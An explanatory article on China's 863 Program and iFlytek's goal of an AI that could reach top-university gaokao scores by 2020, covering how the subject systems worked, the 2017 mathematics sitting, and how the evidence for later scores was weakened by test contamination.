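# China's 863 Program goal of an AI with top-university gaokao scores by 2020

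## What did the project promise, and what would have counted as success?

In 2015 China's Ministry of Science and Technology launched a research project to build a computer system that could answer school exam questions as well as a good pupil. iFlytek, the speech-technology company that led the work, soon publicly set the goal that by 2020 the system would sit the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam, and score high enough for a leading university. Officials, executives and reporters worded this goal differently over the next three years, so the same result could meet one version of the goal but not another.

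### The exam and the first-tier line

Universities in mainland China admit undergraduates almost entirely on their gaokao total. The exam begins on 7 June each year, and about 9.4 million people sat it in 2017. In most provinces the maximum total was then 750. Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language (nearly always English) carried 150 marks each. The remaining 300 came from a combined paper in either liberal arts (politics, history and geography, at 100 marks each) or science (physics 110, chemistry 100 and biology 90). Science candidates also sat a harder mathematics paper.

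Provinces run the gaokao, so it is several exams rather than one. Beijing set its own papers, while many provinces used national ones. Chongqing switched to the national papers only in 2016. Some maximum scores also differed, with Shanghai's set at 660.

Computers have long checked the multiple-choice answers in the gaokao. Teachers mark the written answers, including essays, against a common scale (Liu Yuanyuan, *阅卷机器人* ["Marking robots"], Science and Technology Daily, 2016). In Chongqing alone, 210,662 candidates produced more than 800,000 scripts in 2016.

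Provinces then admitted students in batches, with the strongest universities choosing first. For that first batch, each province set a minimum total score, called the first-tier line or, in some press reports, the key-university line. Shanghai's exam authority explained in Kankanews (2017) that it ranks candidates by score after the exam and sets the line according to the number of places in the batch. Scoring above the line makes a candidate eligible but does not guarantee a place. Each university fills its places in order of score, and the lowest score it accepts becomes its own cut-off, which can be far above the province's line.

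The line therefore changes from year to year, and nobody knows it on the day of the exam. It also varies widely between provinces. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (2017), which recruits across the country, listed that year's liberal-arts lines in its admissions summary as 555 out of 750 in Beijing and 483 out of 750 in Shandong. The papers and the competition differed, so the gap does not mean that Shandong's line was easier to reach.

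### The 863 Program and its project

The 863 Program, named for its start in March 1986, was China's state programme for high-technology research. Huanqiu's *科大讯飞成立18周年 中国AI产业迎来成年礼* (2017), an admiring profile of iFlytek, traces the programme to four scientists who urged the government to keep pace with foreign strategic technology. Artificial intelligence fell under automation, one of the original fields. According to the programme's management rules, *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）管理办法*, the science ministry led the civilian side and split each project into sub-projects, the basic units of work. This structure allowed a company in Chengdu to build the mathematics system while iFlytek led the whole project.

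iFlytek itself dates from 1999, when Liu Qingfeng and a group from the University of Science and Technology of China founded it to commercialise Chinese speech synthesis. In 2014 the company began a plan of its own, "Hyper Brain", to make machines that could understand and reason as well as speak. Reporters often treated Hyper Brain and the state project as one thing, which explains some of the disagreement about when the work started.

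The state project first appears in *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）2015年度项目申报指南*, the 863 Program's call for projects for 2015. Its formal title translates as "Key technologies and systems of human-like intelligence based on big data". The call set a term of three years and six lines of research:

- building large stores of knowledge
- understanding and reasoning over that knowledge
- answering questions that link several facts
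- answering language questions
- solving elementary mathematics problems
- joining the results into one test-taking prototype

TMTPost's *Top "Gaokao" Scorers Outperformed AI Robots In Round One Math Exam* dates the project's official launch to 21 July 2015. Liu Yuanyuan reported that by June 2016 more than 30 universities, institutes and companies had joined iFlytek, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. *Robot for Mathematics College Entrance Examination*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues on the mathematics team, lists Chinese, mathematics, history and geography as the four gaokao subjects the project covered, which left out English, politics and all the sciences.

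### Why iFlytek chose an exam

Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chief executive, made the case for the project at a product launch in Beijing in December 2015. Xinhua's *Putting China's AI to the gaokao test* (2015) reports that Liu divided intelligence into three layers: computational intelligence, which is roughly calculation and memory; perceptive intelligence, which covers seeing and hearing; and cognitive intelligence, which is the ability to think and understand. Liu argued that machines had matched or passed people in the first two, but that the third remained far harder. Liu proposed to reach it through speech and language, the company's own field.

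An exam suited the project because Liu could distinguish a pass, which a machine with a large memory could achieve easily, from a score above most candidates, which would take understanding. So Liu called a place in the gaokao "the best proof of its ability to learn and reason" (Cheng Yingqi, *Robot aims for gaokao by 2020*, China Daily, 2015). Liu expected mathematics, physics and chemistry to be relatively easy, since statistical models could handle them, and a history paper or a Chinese composition to be hardest.

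Hu Yu, a vice-president of the company, illustrated the difficulty with a sentence about a father who cannot lift his son because "he" is too heavy. Any reader can tell that "he" is the son, but a program needs information about weight and lifting to work it out. Fu Hongguang, who led the mathematics team, gave a similar example, a traditional puzzle that states the total numbers of heads and legs in a cage of chickens and rabbits and asks how many of each animal there are. The puzzle does not say how many legs each animal has because every child is expected to know.

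The argument for using the exam was sound within limits, but the occasion was commercial. iFlytek already sold marking and homework systems, Xinhua reported that more than 80 million teachers and students used the company's education products, and Liu spoke of a potentially huge market for customised teaching. Cheng Yingqi reported that the Hyper Brain system already performed well in tests of politics and essay writing, but gave no scores. The company risked little by naming an ambitious date in that setting, and the 2020 goal is better read as a statement of intent than as a considered forecast.

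### One goal in several versions

Further statements followed the launch. In May 2016 Li Qianwei (2016) reported an announcement for the Xinhua news agency from Chengdu, where the start-up Zhunxing Yunxue was building the mathematics system. Shanghai Daily's *Robots to sit China's national math exam in 2017* (2016) covered it in English. As late as August 2018, Lou Chao, an iFlytek regional manager, repeated the 2020 date to Cheng Keqiao (2018) in *iFLYTEK*, a company profile on a Chongqing news site.

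| Date | Speaker or document | Target | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 863 Program | Combined test score within the top 20% of secondary-school students | End of a three-year term | 2015 call for projects |
| December 2015 | Liu Qingfeng | Beat 80% of gaokao candidates | 2020 | Cheng Yingqi |
| December 2015 | Liu Qingfeng | Enter first-class universities | "Three to five years" | Xinhua |
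| May 2016 | Hyper Brain plan, no named speaker | Pass the key-university line in Chinese, mathematics and combined liberal arts | 2017 | Li Qianwei |
| May 2016 | Hyper Brain plan, no named speaker | Get into Peking University or Tsinghua University | 2020 | Li Qianwei |
| May 2016 | No named speaker | Gain admission to leading universities | 2020 | Shanghai Daily |
| June 2016 | No named speaker | Sit the gaokao and get into university | None | Liu Yuanyuan |
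| August 2018 | Lou Chao | Pass the admission scores of top-tier universities | 2020 | Cheng Keqiao |

Liu Yuanyuan's version is by far the easiest. Around 80% of candidates won a place at some university or college in 2016, so a machine could have met it with a score well below the median. Under Liu Qingfeng's version, the machine would have had to beat four in five candidates.

Liu Qingfeng equated that 80% mark with qualifying for a key university. This is a fair approximation as a national average, but not in every province. In 2017, first-tier universities admitted from about 9.5% to 30.5% of candidates, depending on the province. A machine would therefore have had to beat about 90% of candidates to enter the first tier in the province with the lowest share, but only about 70% in the province with the highest.

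Peking and Tsinghua stand at the top of the first tier and admit a tiny fraction of candidates, with quotas that heavily favour some provinces. One year's plan at Peking University allotted 800 science places to Beijing, which had 80,000 candidates, and 38 to Shandong, which had 660,000. That is one place for every 100 candidates in Beijing and one for about every 17,000 in Shandong. According to Beijing Morning Post's *北京市高考成绩公布 23所中学分报喜讯* (2017), a pupil with 697 marks came fourth in Beijing's science stream that year. The city's first-tier line for science was 537, 160 marks lower.

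The 863 Program's own target is the only official one, and it is loosely defined. The passage on the project in the 2015 call mentions neither the gaokao nor 2020. It compares the machine with secondary-school students in general, a wider group than the final-year pupils who sit the entrance exam. It also made the project responsible for drawing up the measures of knowledge and ability, so the researchers helped set the standard for their own work. The 2020 deadline came from the company and the press, whereas a three-year term from July 2015 would have ended in 2018.

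### What one subject can show: Beijing in 2017

Beijing's 2017 liberal-arts line was 555 out of 750, or 74%. A candidate who earned marks evenly across the papers would need 111 out of 150 in mathematics to reach it.

Before the 2017 exam, the Chengdu team reported that its system had reached 115 out of 150 (about 77%) on recent Beijing mathematics papers. Lin Hui, the start-up's chief executive, was confident that it would make the first tier in mathematics the next year. But the first-tier line applied to the total score, and no province set one for mathematics alone. A candidate with 115 in mathematics would still have needed 440 of the 600 marks for Chinese, English and the combined paper, and a candidate with a perfect 150 would have needed 405. Those papers included the composition and the history questions, which Liu Qingfeng expected to be hardest.

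As designed, the project covered only four subjects, so it could not have met the first-tier target in Beijing under the ordinary rules, however well its systems worked. Chinese and mathematics carry 150 marks each, and history and geography 100 each, for a total of 500. Beijing's line was 55 marks higher. In Shandong, where the line was 483, a machine could have reached it by losing no more than 17 marks across the four subjects.

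The interim target for 2017 was a little wider because the combined liberal-arts paper includes politics, but it still left out the foreign language. The three papers it covered are worth 600 marks in total. To reach Beijing's full cutoff, a machine would have needed 555 of those marks, or 92.5%. If the cutoff were scaled to the three papers, 444 would have been enough. Li Qianwei's report gives no rule for scaling the cutoff.

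### Terms that the announcements left open

The statements about 2020 do not name a province. The Chengdu team practised on Beijing papers, but a machine has no household registration to determine where it takes the exam, so its developers could have picked a province with a paper that suited the machine or a low admission cutoff.

Nor do they list the subjects. A machine needs a gaokao total to beat 80% of candidates or enter a university, and that total includes English and either politics or the sciences. But the plans shifted to fewer subjects. For 2017, Li Qianwei described three papers, while Shanghai Daily described only a mathematics test. TMTPost wrote in June 2017 that iFlytek was preparing a system for Chinese, history and geography in 2019, and that the mathematics system would take the exam again in 2019 and 2020. Together, those plans still cover only the same four subjects.

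The 2016 announcement was more specific about exam conditions. The machine would work in a closed room without outside network access, start and finish with the human candidates, and print its answers, all under a notary's supervision. The announcement did not say who would mark the scripts. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, but a composition or a long proof needs a marker who applies the same scale as in the real exam and preferably does not know which script came from the machine. iFlytek was in an awkward position because automatic essay marking was itself an early product of the gaokao project.

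The last gap concerns the form in which the machine would receive the exam. Under the 2015 call, the finished prototype was to handle printed papers, recognising both text and figures, and to cope with listening and speaking tests. By May 2016 the plan was to feed in an electronic copy of the paper. In the setup that Fu and colleagues describe, the mathematics system received the wording as text, the formulas in typesetting code and the diagrams as XML, a structured text format that represents a figure as a list of labelled parts. A pupil facing a geometry question has to see which lines meet and where. Giving the machine that information answers part of the question for it, and the same problem would arise more often in a geography paper full of maps.

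## How did the project's systems answer exam questions?

The project's teams built a separate program for each subject. The mathematics team coded its subject as rules, because a mathematics question contains most of the facts needed to solve it and the rest come from a limited set of definitions and theorems. History and geography questions require wide knowledge of the world, so the humanities teams mostly wrote programs that searched for stored text similar to the question. The mathematics system, AI-MATHS, was the most complete and scored 105 out of 150 on a 2017 exam paper.

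### From a mathematics question to logic

AI-MATHS, which Fu and colleagues call RMCEE, worked in two stages. A language module translated the question into first-order logic, a notation in which each statement names a relation and the things it connects, such as "crosses (line L, side BC)". A reasoning module then solved the problem using only those statements, so any mistake in the translation carried over into its reasoning.

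Both modules used a knowledge graph, a set of facts stored as entities linked by named relations. The team built its core by hand from Chinese textbooks, with algebra and geometry at the top and narrower classes such as sequences and polygons below. It also marked some relations as symmetrical, so that "line AB intersects circle O" and "circle O intersects line AB" counted as the same fact. Software then added 22,638 facts from encyclopedia pages, other online texts and the team's own exercises. Pattern matching found just over half of these, and a neural network found about a quarter.

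The team wrote about 8,000 templates by hand for simple sentences, each linking a phrasing to a mathematical relation. Exam questions also contain long compound sentences that fit no template. For these, the program used a method that Fu and colleagues call entity combination, which they illustrate with the sentence "The line L intersects the side BC of the triangle ABC at point P".

First, a tagging program trained on hand-labelled examples picks out the four entities: line L, triangle ABC, side BC and point P. The program then sets up a table with a row and a column for each. The order within a pair does not matter, so there are six pairs to fill. For each pair, the knowledge graph supplies every relation that could hold between entities of those types. For example, the graph classifies side BC as a kind of segment and a segment as a kind of line, so line L and side BC are given all the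 relations possible between two lines.

| Pair | Candidate relations | Relation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Line L and triangle ABC | Line crosses triangle; line lies outside it | Line crosses triangle |
| Line L and side BC | Crossing; parallel; perpendicular; "faceted" (probably skew) | Crossing |
| Line L and point P | Point on line; point off line | Point on line |
| Triangle ABC and side BC | Triangle has this edge | Triangle has this edge |
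| Triangle ABC and point P | Point in, on or outside triangle | Point in triangle |
| Side BC and point P | Point on line; point off line; midpoint | Point on line |

Finally, the program cuts the 15 candidates to six by deleting those with low reliability, though Fu and colleagues do not explain how it measures reliability. They also describe a second check, in which the reasoning module tries to solve the problem and the program accepts a candidate relation if the module succeeds. This would catch readings that produce no solution, but it would miss misreadings, since a misread question can still have one.

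Even in the published example, the program made a doubtful choice. It kept "in triangle" when "on triangle" was available, although point P lies on side BC and therefore on the edge of the triangle. The choice may do no harm here, but other questions depend on that distinction.

### From logic to a written solution

The reasoning module held about 1,700 rules covering the axioms, definitions and theorems of school mathematics. They ran on Drools, a rule engine, which is software that applies each rule whenever its conditions hold. For example, one rule applies when the recorded facts include the midpoints of two sides of a triangle and a segment joining them. It records the segment as a midline of the triangle, and other rules can then use that fact.

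The program reasoned forwards from the given conditions and backwards from the conclusion it had to reach. To simplify expressions or do calculations, it called Maple, a commercial algebra program. It also had a library of strategies for steps that rules alone would not produce, such as drawing an extra line, introducing a variable or trying proof by contradiction.

The team also gave AI-MATHS about 300 stored solution patterns, which it called cognitive reasoning models. The team made them by running the program on thousands of problems, extracting recurring pieces from the solutions and joining the pieces with an algorithm that biologists use to assemble DNA sequences. If a new problem matched a pattern, the program could write out its working. Otherwise it kept calculating and applying rules until it met a stopping condition.

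Fu Hongguang told Li Qianwei in 2016 that the machine would build its knowledge by reasoning, unlike the study devices on sale, which stored banks of questions. The stored patterns partly support this claim because they came from the program's own solutions, but people supplied the templates and the core of the knowledge graph.

Fu and colleagues present AI-MATHS's written solutions as human-like. One solution answers a two-part question about the ellipse x²/a² + y²/b² = 1. The first part asks for the ellipse's exact equation, and the second asks for the largest area of a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the left end of the ellipse and its other two corners on the curve. AI-MATHS answered x²/4 + y²/3 = 1 and 144/49, and the area is correct for that ellipse.

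The working is much weaker than the answers. In step 4 the program places a vertical line at x = 0, but in step 13 it places the same line at x = −√(a² − b²), which cannot be zero because a is greater than b. The facts cited for the last main step of the first part establish only that b² = 3a/2. That fits a = 2 and b² = 3, but it also fits a = 3 and b² = 4.5, so the working omits whatever condition determined the values. In the second part, the program cites ten earlier lines and then states the maximum without showing the algebra, so a teacher who gives marks for method would have nothing to assess at the hardest point of the question.

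### History: searching and matching

The history teams focused on multiple-choice questions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Taking Up the Gaokao Challenge* (2016), drew on Wikipedia for knowledge. Their program found pages whose titles or text matched the question, used the context to separate pages with similar names, and ranked and filtered the results. It then judged each option by how closely the remaining evidence related to it. The program clearly beat the simpler methods they compared it with on recent history tests. Fu and colleagues cite this paper as the project's work on geography, although its tests were in history.

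A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, one of iFlytek's partners, measured the difficulty in more detail. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2017) acknowledge an 863 grant from 2015 in *Which is the Effective Way for Gaokao*. They collected real history questions set across the country between 2011 and 2015 and removed those with graphs or tables. They divided the remaining 744 into 160 questions whose four options were names of people, events, dynasties and the like, and 584 whose options were sentences.

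One question with names as options says that the Soviet Union founded an economic council for the socialist countries after the Second World War, and asks which Western measure the council was meant to counter. The answer is the Marshall Plan. A question with sentences as options asks why China's rulers kept merchants at the bottom of society for centuries. One of the options is that merchants "are not engaged in production".

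Guo and colleagues tried two methods. The first was retrieval, which means searching a body of text for passages related to a query. For each option, their program computed seven scores from Baidu's online encyclopedia:

- three for how well the question and option together matched whole articles, paragraphs and sentences
- three for how often names in the question and the option appeared together in the same article, paragraph or sentence
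- one for the number of links between the articles on those names

The program multiplied each score by a weight, added the results and chose the option with the highest total. It learned the weights from about 50,000 practice questions, with one set for names and another for sentences.

The second method joined the question to each option and used a neural network to estimate how likely the resulting statement was to be true. The network had a permanent memory of 198 sentences summarising the history syllabus. As it processed the background to a question word by word, it pulled related material from those sentences into a temporary memory, which it then compared with each option.

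| Method | Options are names (160) | Options are sentences (584) | All questions (744) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Retrieval | 49.38% | 28.60% | About 33% |
| Neural network | 45.63% | 45.72% | 45.70% |
| Both combined | 52.50% | 45.37% | 46.90% |

Retrieval did well on questions whose answers were names because the question usually describes the right answer, so an article that matches the description is likely to contain the name. When the answers were sentences, the correct one might share no words with the question. Retrieval got 167 of these questions right, compared with about 146 expected from guessing.

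The neural network's advantage on sentences was real, but the syllabus memory probably contributed little to it. An existing design without that memory, the dynamic memory network, scored 45.16% overall, only four questions fewer. Combining retrieval with the neural network gained another nine questions. (Guo and colleagues' discussion gives the combined score as 42.60%, but their results for the two groups agree with 46.90%.)

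These scores may also slightly overstate the programs' ability. Guo and colleagues do not describe checking whether the 50,000 practice questions included any of the exam questions used for testing. Such overlap, known as contamination, would let a program answer some questions from memory. Even so, the best system got fewer than half of the questions right, on a set that left out every graph and table.

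Much of a history exam requires written answers, and researchers again treated the task as a search. *One-shot Learning for Question-Answering in Gaokao History Challenge* (Zhang and Zhao, 2018) describes parallel work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and lists no 863 funding. Experts divided three textbooks into 1,929 passages, one for each fact that pupils had to master. The researchers then matched each question by hand to the passage that answered it, and trained a neural network to find the right passage. Every test question therefore had its answer in the collection. The program did not combine facts or write an argument, as a candidate in the exam must.

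### Geography without the maps

Geography was harder still, since its questions nearly always come with a map, chart or other figure. A team at Nanjing University, also funded by the 863 Program, collected 1,863 written-answer questions from real and mock exams and divided them into 2,711 simpler ones. Its program attempted only about a quarter of these, the 685 that asked about circumstances, effects or measures. The team chose them because they depended less on figures, which the program could not read.

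A domain expert worked through textbooks to build a knowledge graph of 1,243 nodes and 1,979 links. Each node held a short piece of text, such as "Geological hazard", and each link held a relation, such as "negative effect". Software then enlarged the graph by about a fifth.

One question asked candidates to explain, in terms of terrain, how natural conditions held back the economy of Guizhou, a province in south-west China. The program used a template to classify the question as asking about negative effects, with terrain as the aspect. It then found the nodes that matched words in the question, including "Terrain", and ranked the other nodes by closeness to them. It measured closeness by simulating a walk along the links that kept jumping back to the starting nodes, so nearby nodes got the most visits. "Geological hazard" ranked above "Poorly-established infrastructure" because it was closer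 to "Terrain". After removing nodes of the wrong type, the program joined the text of the top few into an answer.

The team scored these answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of the returned points that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct points that the program returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. If a question had three correct points and a program returned five points, only one of them correct, it would score 0.25. The Nanjing program averaged 0.26 when it returned five points. A standard text-search method stayed below 0.1.

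The team concluded that the bottleneck was the graph, which lacked many of the concepts that the questions mentioned. The program assigned 96% of the questions to the right type. When the researchers matched the questions to the graph by hand, so that the program started from the correct nodes, F1 rose only to 0.31.

Some of the same researchers then tried to separate seeing a map from reasoning about it. In *GeoSQA*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2019) gathered 4,110 multiple-choice geography questions and had 30 undergraduates with excellent school records in geography describe every figure in words. The students had to include all the information relevant to the options without drawing any conclusions from it. A later state research programme funded the work, under a grant that Fu and colleagues also acknowledge.

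Huang and colleagues tested seven methods, including two based on BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on large amounts of text. Scores ranged from 23% to just over 26%, compared with 25% for guessing, and supplying the descriptions of the figures did not help. These scores are limited evidence of what BERT could do, because the researchers had trained the neural methods on general language tasks and not on geography questions. But they do show that converting the maps into text would not have been enough for the systems of the time to answer the questions well.

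### Chinese: borrowed sentences

*Answer Prediction of Reading Comprehension* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for the Chinese-language exam, built at Shanxi University with 863 funding. It answered multiple-choice questions about a passage by finding the sentences most relevant to the question and checking whether they supported each option, based on similar wording, opposites and negation. An option that drew a conclusion from the whole passage would be hard to judge this way.

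Results on the composition looked better. In *Leveraging Diverse Lexical Chains to Construct Essays for Chinese College Entrance Examination*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2017) tested an essay-writing program at Peking University on ten one-word topics from past exams. Ten experienced teachers gave the essays an average mark of 49.78 out of 60. The paper acknowledges an 863 grant from 2015 but presents the program as a teaching aid, so the program's connection with iFlytek's project is uncertain.

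The program built its essay entirely from existing sentences. It searched 800 essays for ones on the topic and grouped related words in them into chains, each representing a subtopic. For the topic "setback", one chain included "brave", "determination" and "confidence". The program then picked seven varied subtopics, took four sentences for each and arranged them roughly by their positions in the original essays. The finished essay had about 1,000 characters, the usual length in the exam.

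The composition mark of 49.78 out of 60 is 83%, a higher share than AI-MATHS earned in mathematics, although Liu Qingfeng had expected composition to be among the hardest tasks. The marks are weak evidence of writing ability because the teachers were judging sentences that people had written. Li and colleagues had also checked that their collection contained relevant sentences for all ten topics. *Extractive Essay Generation for College Entrance Examination* (2020), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a similar program that uses a neural network to arrange the sentences. Experts judged that its essays reached the average for the second level of Beijing's marking scale.

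### The cost of each new subject

The 863 Program wanted a single prototype, but little of what was built for one subject would have been useful in another. For example, a rule about midlines doesn't help with a history exam, and a graph of Guizhou's terrain doesn't help with a question about an ellipse. To add physics or politics, a team would have had to start again with new textbooks, experts and templates.

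Adding more entries would not easily have closed the gap either, because exams require knowledge that textbooks leave out. Huang and colleagues named missing common sense as one reason for the near-random scores in geography. To solve mathematics puzzles like Fu Hongguang's chickens and rabbits, a system would have needed a separate entry for every everyday object an examiner might choose. In 2019, a year before the deadline, Fu and colleagues still listed problems drawn from real life and common sense as a subject for further research.

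## What did the machines score in 2017, and was the 2020 goal met?

On 7 June 2017, AI-MATHS, the project's mathematics system, scored 105 out of 150 on Beijing's liberal-arts mathematics paper, close to the human average, and 100 on a second paper. There is no public evidence that any of the project's systems ever took a full set of gaokao papers, or that the project met its 2020 goal.

### The sitting in Chengdu

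The machine took only the mathematics exam, instead of the three exams announced a year earlier, and it started later than the human candidates. The day before, Caixin Global's *China’s Brightest at College Entrance Exams Get Tough New Competition* reported that the machine would begin at about 5 p.m., after the candidates had finished, in a meeting room in a Chengdu office building. The exam paper was no longer secret by then, so the test could be fair only if the machine was cut off from outside help.

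According to a press release from Chengdu Hi-tech Zone (2017), where the start-up Zhunxing Yunxue is based, the external network was off and invigilators watched while the machine read an electronic copy of the paper and worked out its answers on its own servers. Teachers then marked the answers. Chen, in *Robot scores in China's national maths exam*, identified the invigilators as government inspectors.

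*AI gets so-so grade in Chinese university entrance exam* (2017), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, says that a big screen showed the questions and the machine's answers while three people kept score. The markers therefore almost certainly knew they were marking a machine's work, which could have affected how they marked the written solutions, worth 80 of the 150 points on Beijing's paper.

AI-MATHS finished the Beijing paper in 22 minutes and the second, a national paper known as National II, in 10. Candidates have two hours for each paper. Most reports led with the speed, which does not affect gaokao scores.

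The zone's release leaves some doubt about which paper AI-MATHS took. It opens by saying that the system attempted questions from the 2017 gaokao, but it also refers to a Beijing "mock examination". Xinhua's *Chinese AI robot takes college entrance math test* (2017) calls it the Beijing test paper, and Fu and colleagues, who built the system, list it as Beijing's 2017 entrance exam. "Mock" probably describes the event, since a machine cannot officially take the gaokao.

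### Where the marks went

Chen describes one of the easier questions, about the complex number (1 − i)(a + i), where i is the square root of −1 and a is an ordinary number. The number lies in the upper-left quarter of a graph, and the question asks which values a can take. Multiplying out gives (a + 1) + (1 − a)i. Here a + 1 must be negative and 1 − a must be positive, so a must be less than −1. Every term in the question has a fixed mathematical meaning, and AI-MATHS answered the question correctly.

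Everyday words caused more trouble. Lin Hui, the start-up's chief executive, said that the program could not make sense of "students" and "teachers" in another question and scored zero on it. In *Machine passes gaokao math test*, Huang Zhiling (2017) also gives "investment" and "financial management" as examples, though these may come from an earlier test. One would expect such gaps in a system whose knowledge graph was built around mathematics textbooks.

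However, wording may not explain most of the lost marks. AI-MATHS lost 45 marks on the Beijing paper, and no single question seems to have carried more than 14, so Lin's example accounts for less than a third of the loss. Fu and colleagues' 2019 paper does not break down the score of 105 by question, so it is unclear how much of the rest came from misread questions and how much from failed reasoning.

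### An average candidate

Fu and colleagues give the students' average as 105.15, which puts the machine level with a typical candidate. AFP compared the machine with Beijing's liberal-arts candidates from the year before, whose average of 109 was higher than its score. RADII, an online magazine about China, wrote that the machine had beaten the human average, but neither figure supports this.

The score was also lower than the team had hoped. In 2016 the team had reported a score of 115 on recent Beijing papers, and Li Qianwei wrote that the system could solve the hardest closing question in under two minutes. In February 2017 AI-MATHS took a test alongside 43 final-year pupils at a Chengdu high school and scored 93, just above the pass mark of 90. The pupils averaged 106, according to Huang Zhiling. One of them, She Yujia, had expected to lose to the system after hearing about AlphaGo,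 Google's Go-playing program, but scored 135.

The team then named 110 as its goal for June. Lin called the 105 "satisfactory" and hoped for more than 130 the following year.

The score probably fell from 115 to 93 more because the exams were different than because the program had changed. The 115 came from past exams that the team could study, whereas the school test was presumably new to the machine. If so, the two scores from June 2017 are a better guide to its ability than the 2016 claim.

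A candidate who scored 105 in mathematics would have needed 75% of the remaining marks to reach Beijing's first-tier line that year. But the best history program in Guo and colleagues' tests scored under 50%.

### A rival system in Beijing

On the same day, a machine called Aidam scored 134 out of 150 in a contest in Beijing. Aidam belonged to the tutoring company Xuebajun, which TMTPost calls Haster Learner, and was not part of the gaokao project, so its score does not count towards the project's goal. Reporters often covered the two machines together.

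Aidam competed against six former top scorers in the liberal-arts gaokao, who worked in three groups and scored 146, 140 and 119. Aidam beat one of the groups and finished one mark below the average of all three, but TMTPost presented the result as a defeat for the machine. Duo Ligang, Xinjiang's top liberal-arts scorer in 2015, was in the group that scored 119 and admitted that they had made calculation mistakes.

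The two machines worked similarly. Aidam translated a question into formal language, searched a network of mathematical knowledge for the relevant points, derived a solution and translated it back into ordinary language. Xuebajun could also draw on a very large stock of material, claiming 70 million users by May 2015 and more than 10 billion solved questions.

The 29-mark gap between the machines is hard to interpret because TMTPost reports that AI-MATHS had no internet access but does not say whether Aidam did, or which paper Aidam took. RADII gives the completion time in the contest as 9 minutes 47 seconds, but adds that the developers had reportedly slowed the program by a factor of up to six to make the result look more realistic. If the contest was otherwise fair, it suggests that a machine could already earn a strong mathematics mark in 2017. Xuebajun's founder, Zhang Kailei, said the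 company chose mathematics partly because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart.

### The developers' later scores

Fu and colleagues' 2019 paper reports better results for AI-MATHS on eight liberal-arts exam papers, with a mean score of 118. The last exam paper listed is identified only by place and date, and is presumably a practice paper, since the gaokao takes place in June.

| Paper | Multiple choice | Fill-in answers | Written solutions | Written questions scoring zero | Total |
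|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2013 | 40 | 20 | 46 | 2 | 106 |
| Beijing 2014 | 35 | 20 | 68 | 0 | 123 |
| Beijing 2015 | 30 | 25 | 67 | 1 | 122 |
| Beijing 2016 | 40 | 25 | 53 | 1 | 118 |
| Beijing 2017 | 40 | 20 | 61 | 0 | 121 |
| Shandong 2017 | 45 | 20 | 46 | 0 | 111 |
| National II 2017 | 60 | 20 | 36 | 3 | 116 |
| Beijing, 22 July 2017 | 35 | 25 | 67 | 0 | 127 |

All eight papers came from the training set of about 500 real and practice exams that the team used to develop the system, so the test was clearly contaminated. This matters even though people built the system largely by hand, because the team wrote its language templates from sample texts and exercises. If the program couldn't handle a phrase in one of these papers, someone could have added a template for it.

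On the two papers from 7 June, the Beijing score rose from 105 to 121 and the National II score from 100 to 116, a gain of 16 marks on each. Some of this may reflect a better program, but the developers had seen both papers by then, so the gain could also come from fixes aimed at specific questions.

The maximum marks in the heading of Fu and colleagues' table need correcting. They add up to 145 because they allow for only five fill-in questions at 5 marks each, and a sixth would bring the Beijing papers to 150. Assuming six fill-in questions per paper, AI-MATHS got 44 of 48 multiple-choice questions right across the six Beijing papers (92%) and 27 of 36 fill-in questions (75%). It earned 362 of the 480 marks for written solutions (75%). A program that calculates well has an advantage on multiple choice, since it can check each option against the question.

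The heading does not fit the other two papers, because it allows for eight multiple-choice questions and the machine got nine right on the Shandong paper and 12 on National II. On National II, the machine scored 80 marks for short answers, which leaves at most 70 for written solutions. It earned 36 of these, with 12 on each of three questions and nothing on the other three. A pupil who is stuck can usually earn a mark or two for a sensible first step, so the zeros suggest that the program sometimes failed at the outset, either because it misread the question or found no way to begin.

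AI-MATHS also scored 123 on secret mock exams from iFlytek, which is a more informative result. If the Chengdu team had not seen the questions, this is the best evidence that the system improved on its score of 105. But Fu and colleagues do not say when the test took place, how difficult it was or who marked it, and iFlytek was testing part of its own project.

### Japan's earlier attempt

The Chinese project had a Japanese forerunner, the Todai Robot Project, named after the University of Tokyo's short name. It began in 2011 and aimed to build a system that could pass the university's entrance exam. In 2016 Li Qianwei gave Japan's target date as 2020, the same as China's. The Japanese project ended in 2016.

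Fu and colleagues claim that AI-MATHS outperforms the Japanese system, Todai. Both systems used the algebra program Maple, but Fu and colleagues write that Todai had no natural language processing component and accepted only limited formats. The claim about language processing is doubtful, because their own bibliography lists a 2014 paper by Todai researchers whose title describes "a first step toward wide coverage natural language math problem solving". They report no test of both systems on the same questions, so their claim of better performance rests on a comparison of designs.

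### What is known up to 2020

iFlytek did publicise a success in a different exam. In November 2017 it announced that its medical robot had passed the written part of China's national licensing exam for doctors. China Daily's *Chinese robot becomes world's first machine to pass medical exam* (2017) gives the score as 456, which was 96 above the pass mark. Cheng Keqiao later reported that this placed it in the top 4% of 530,000 candidates and that several hospitals were using the system. Cheng describes the medical robot alongside the gaokao project, but neither report says that it came out of the project's research.

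The medical result also complicates Liu Qingfeng's argument that beating 80% of candidates would take more than memory. The medical robot apparently beat 96%, but a licensing exam covers a large body of recorded knowledge, so a high rank may mainly show that a system is good at storing and finding facts.

Marking was a more direct use of the work, beginning with iFlytek's automatic essay marking. In Chengdu, Li Qianwei described smart pens that recorded pupils' handwritten answers so that software could mark tests and homework. Song (2017) reported in *Chinese AI program sits down for the Gaokao* that Lin's company wanted to build a scoring machine to reduce teachers' workload, and later to extend its system to all the science subjects. Marking is easier than taking the exam in one important respect, because the software can start from a model answer.

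Lou Chao of iFlytek repeated the 2020 gaokao goal to Cheng Keqiao in August 2018. If the project's three-year term ran from the official launch, it had ended the month before. The only gaokao results in Cheng's article were the 105 and 100 from June 2017. Fu and colleagues reported no newer attempt at a live exam in their paper a year later.

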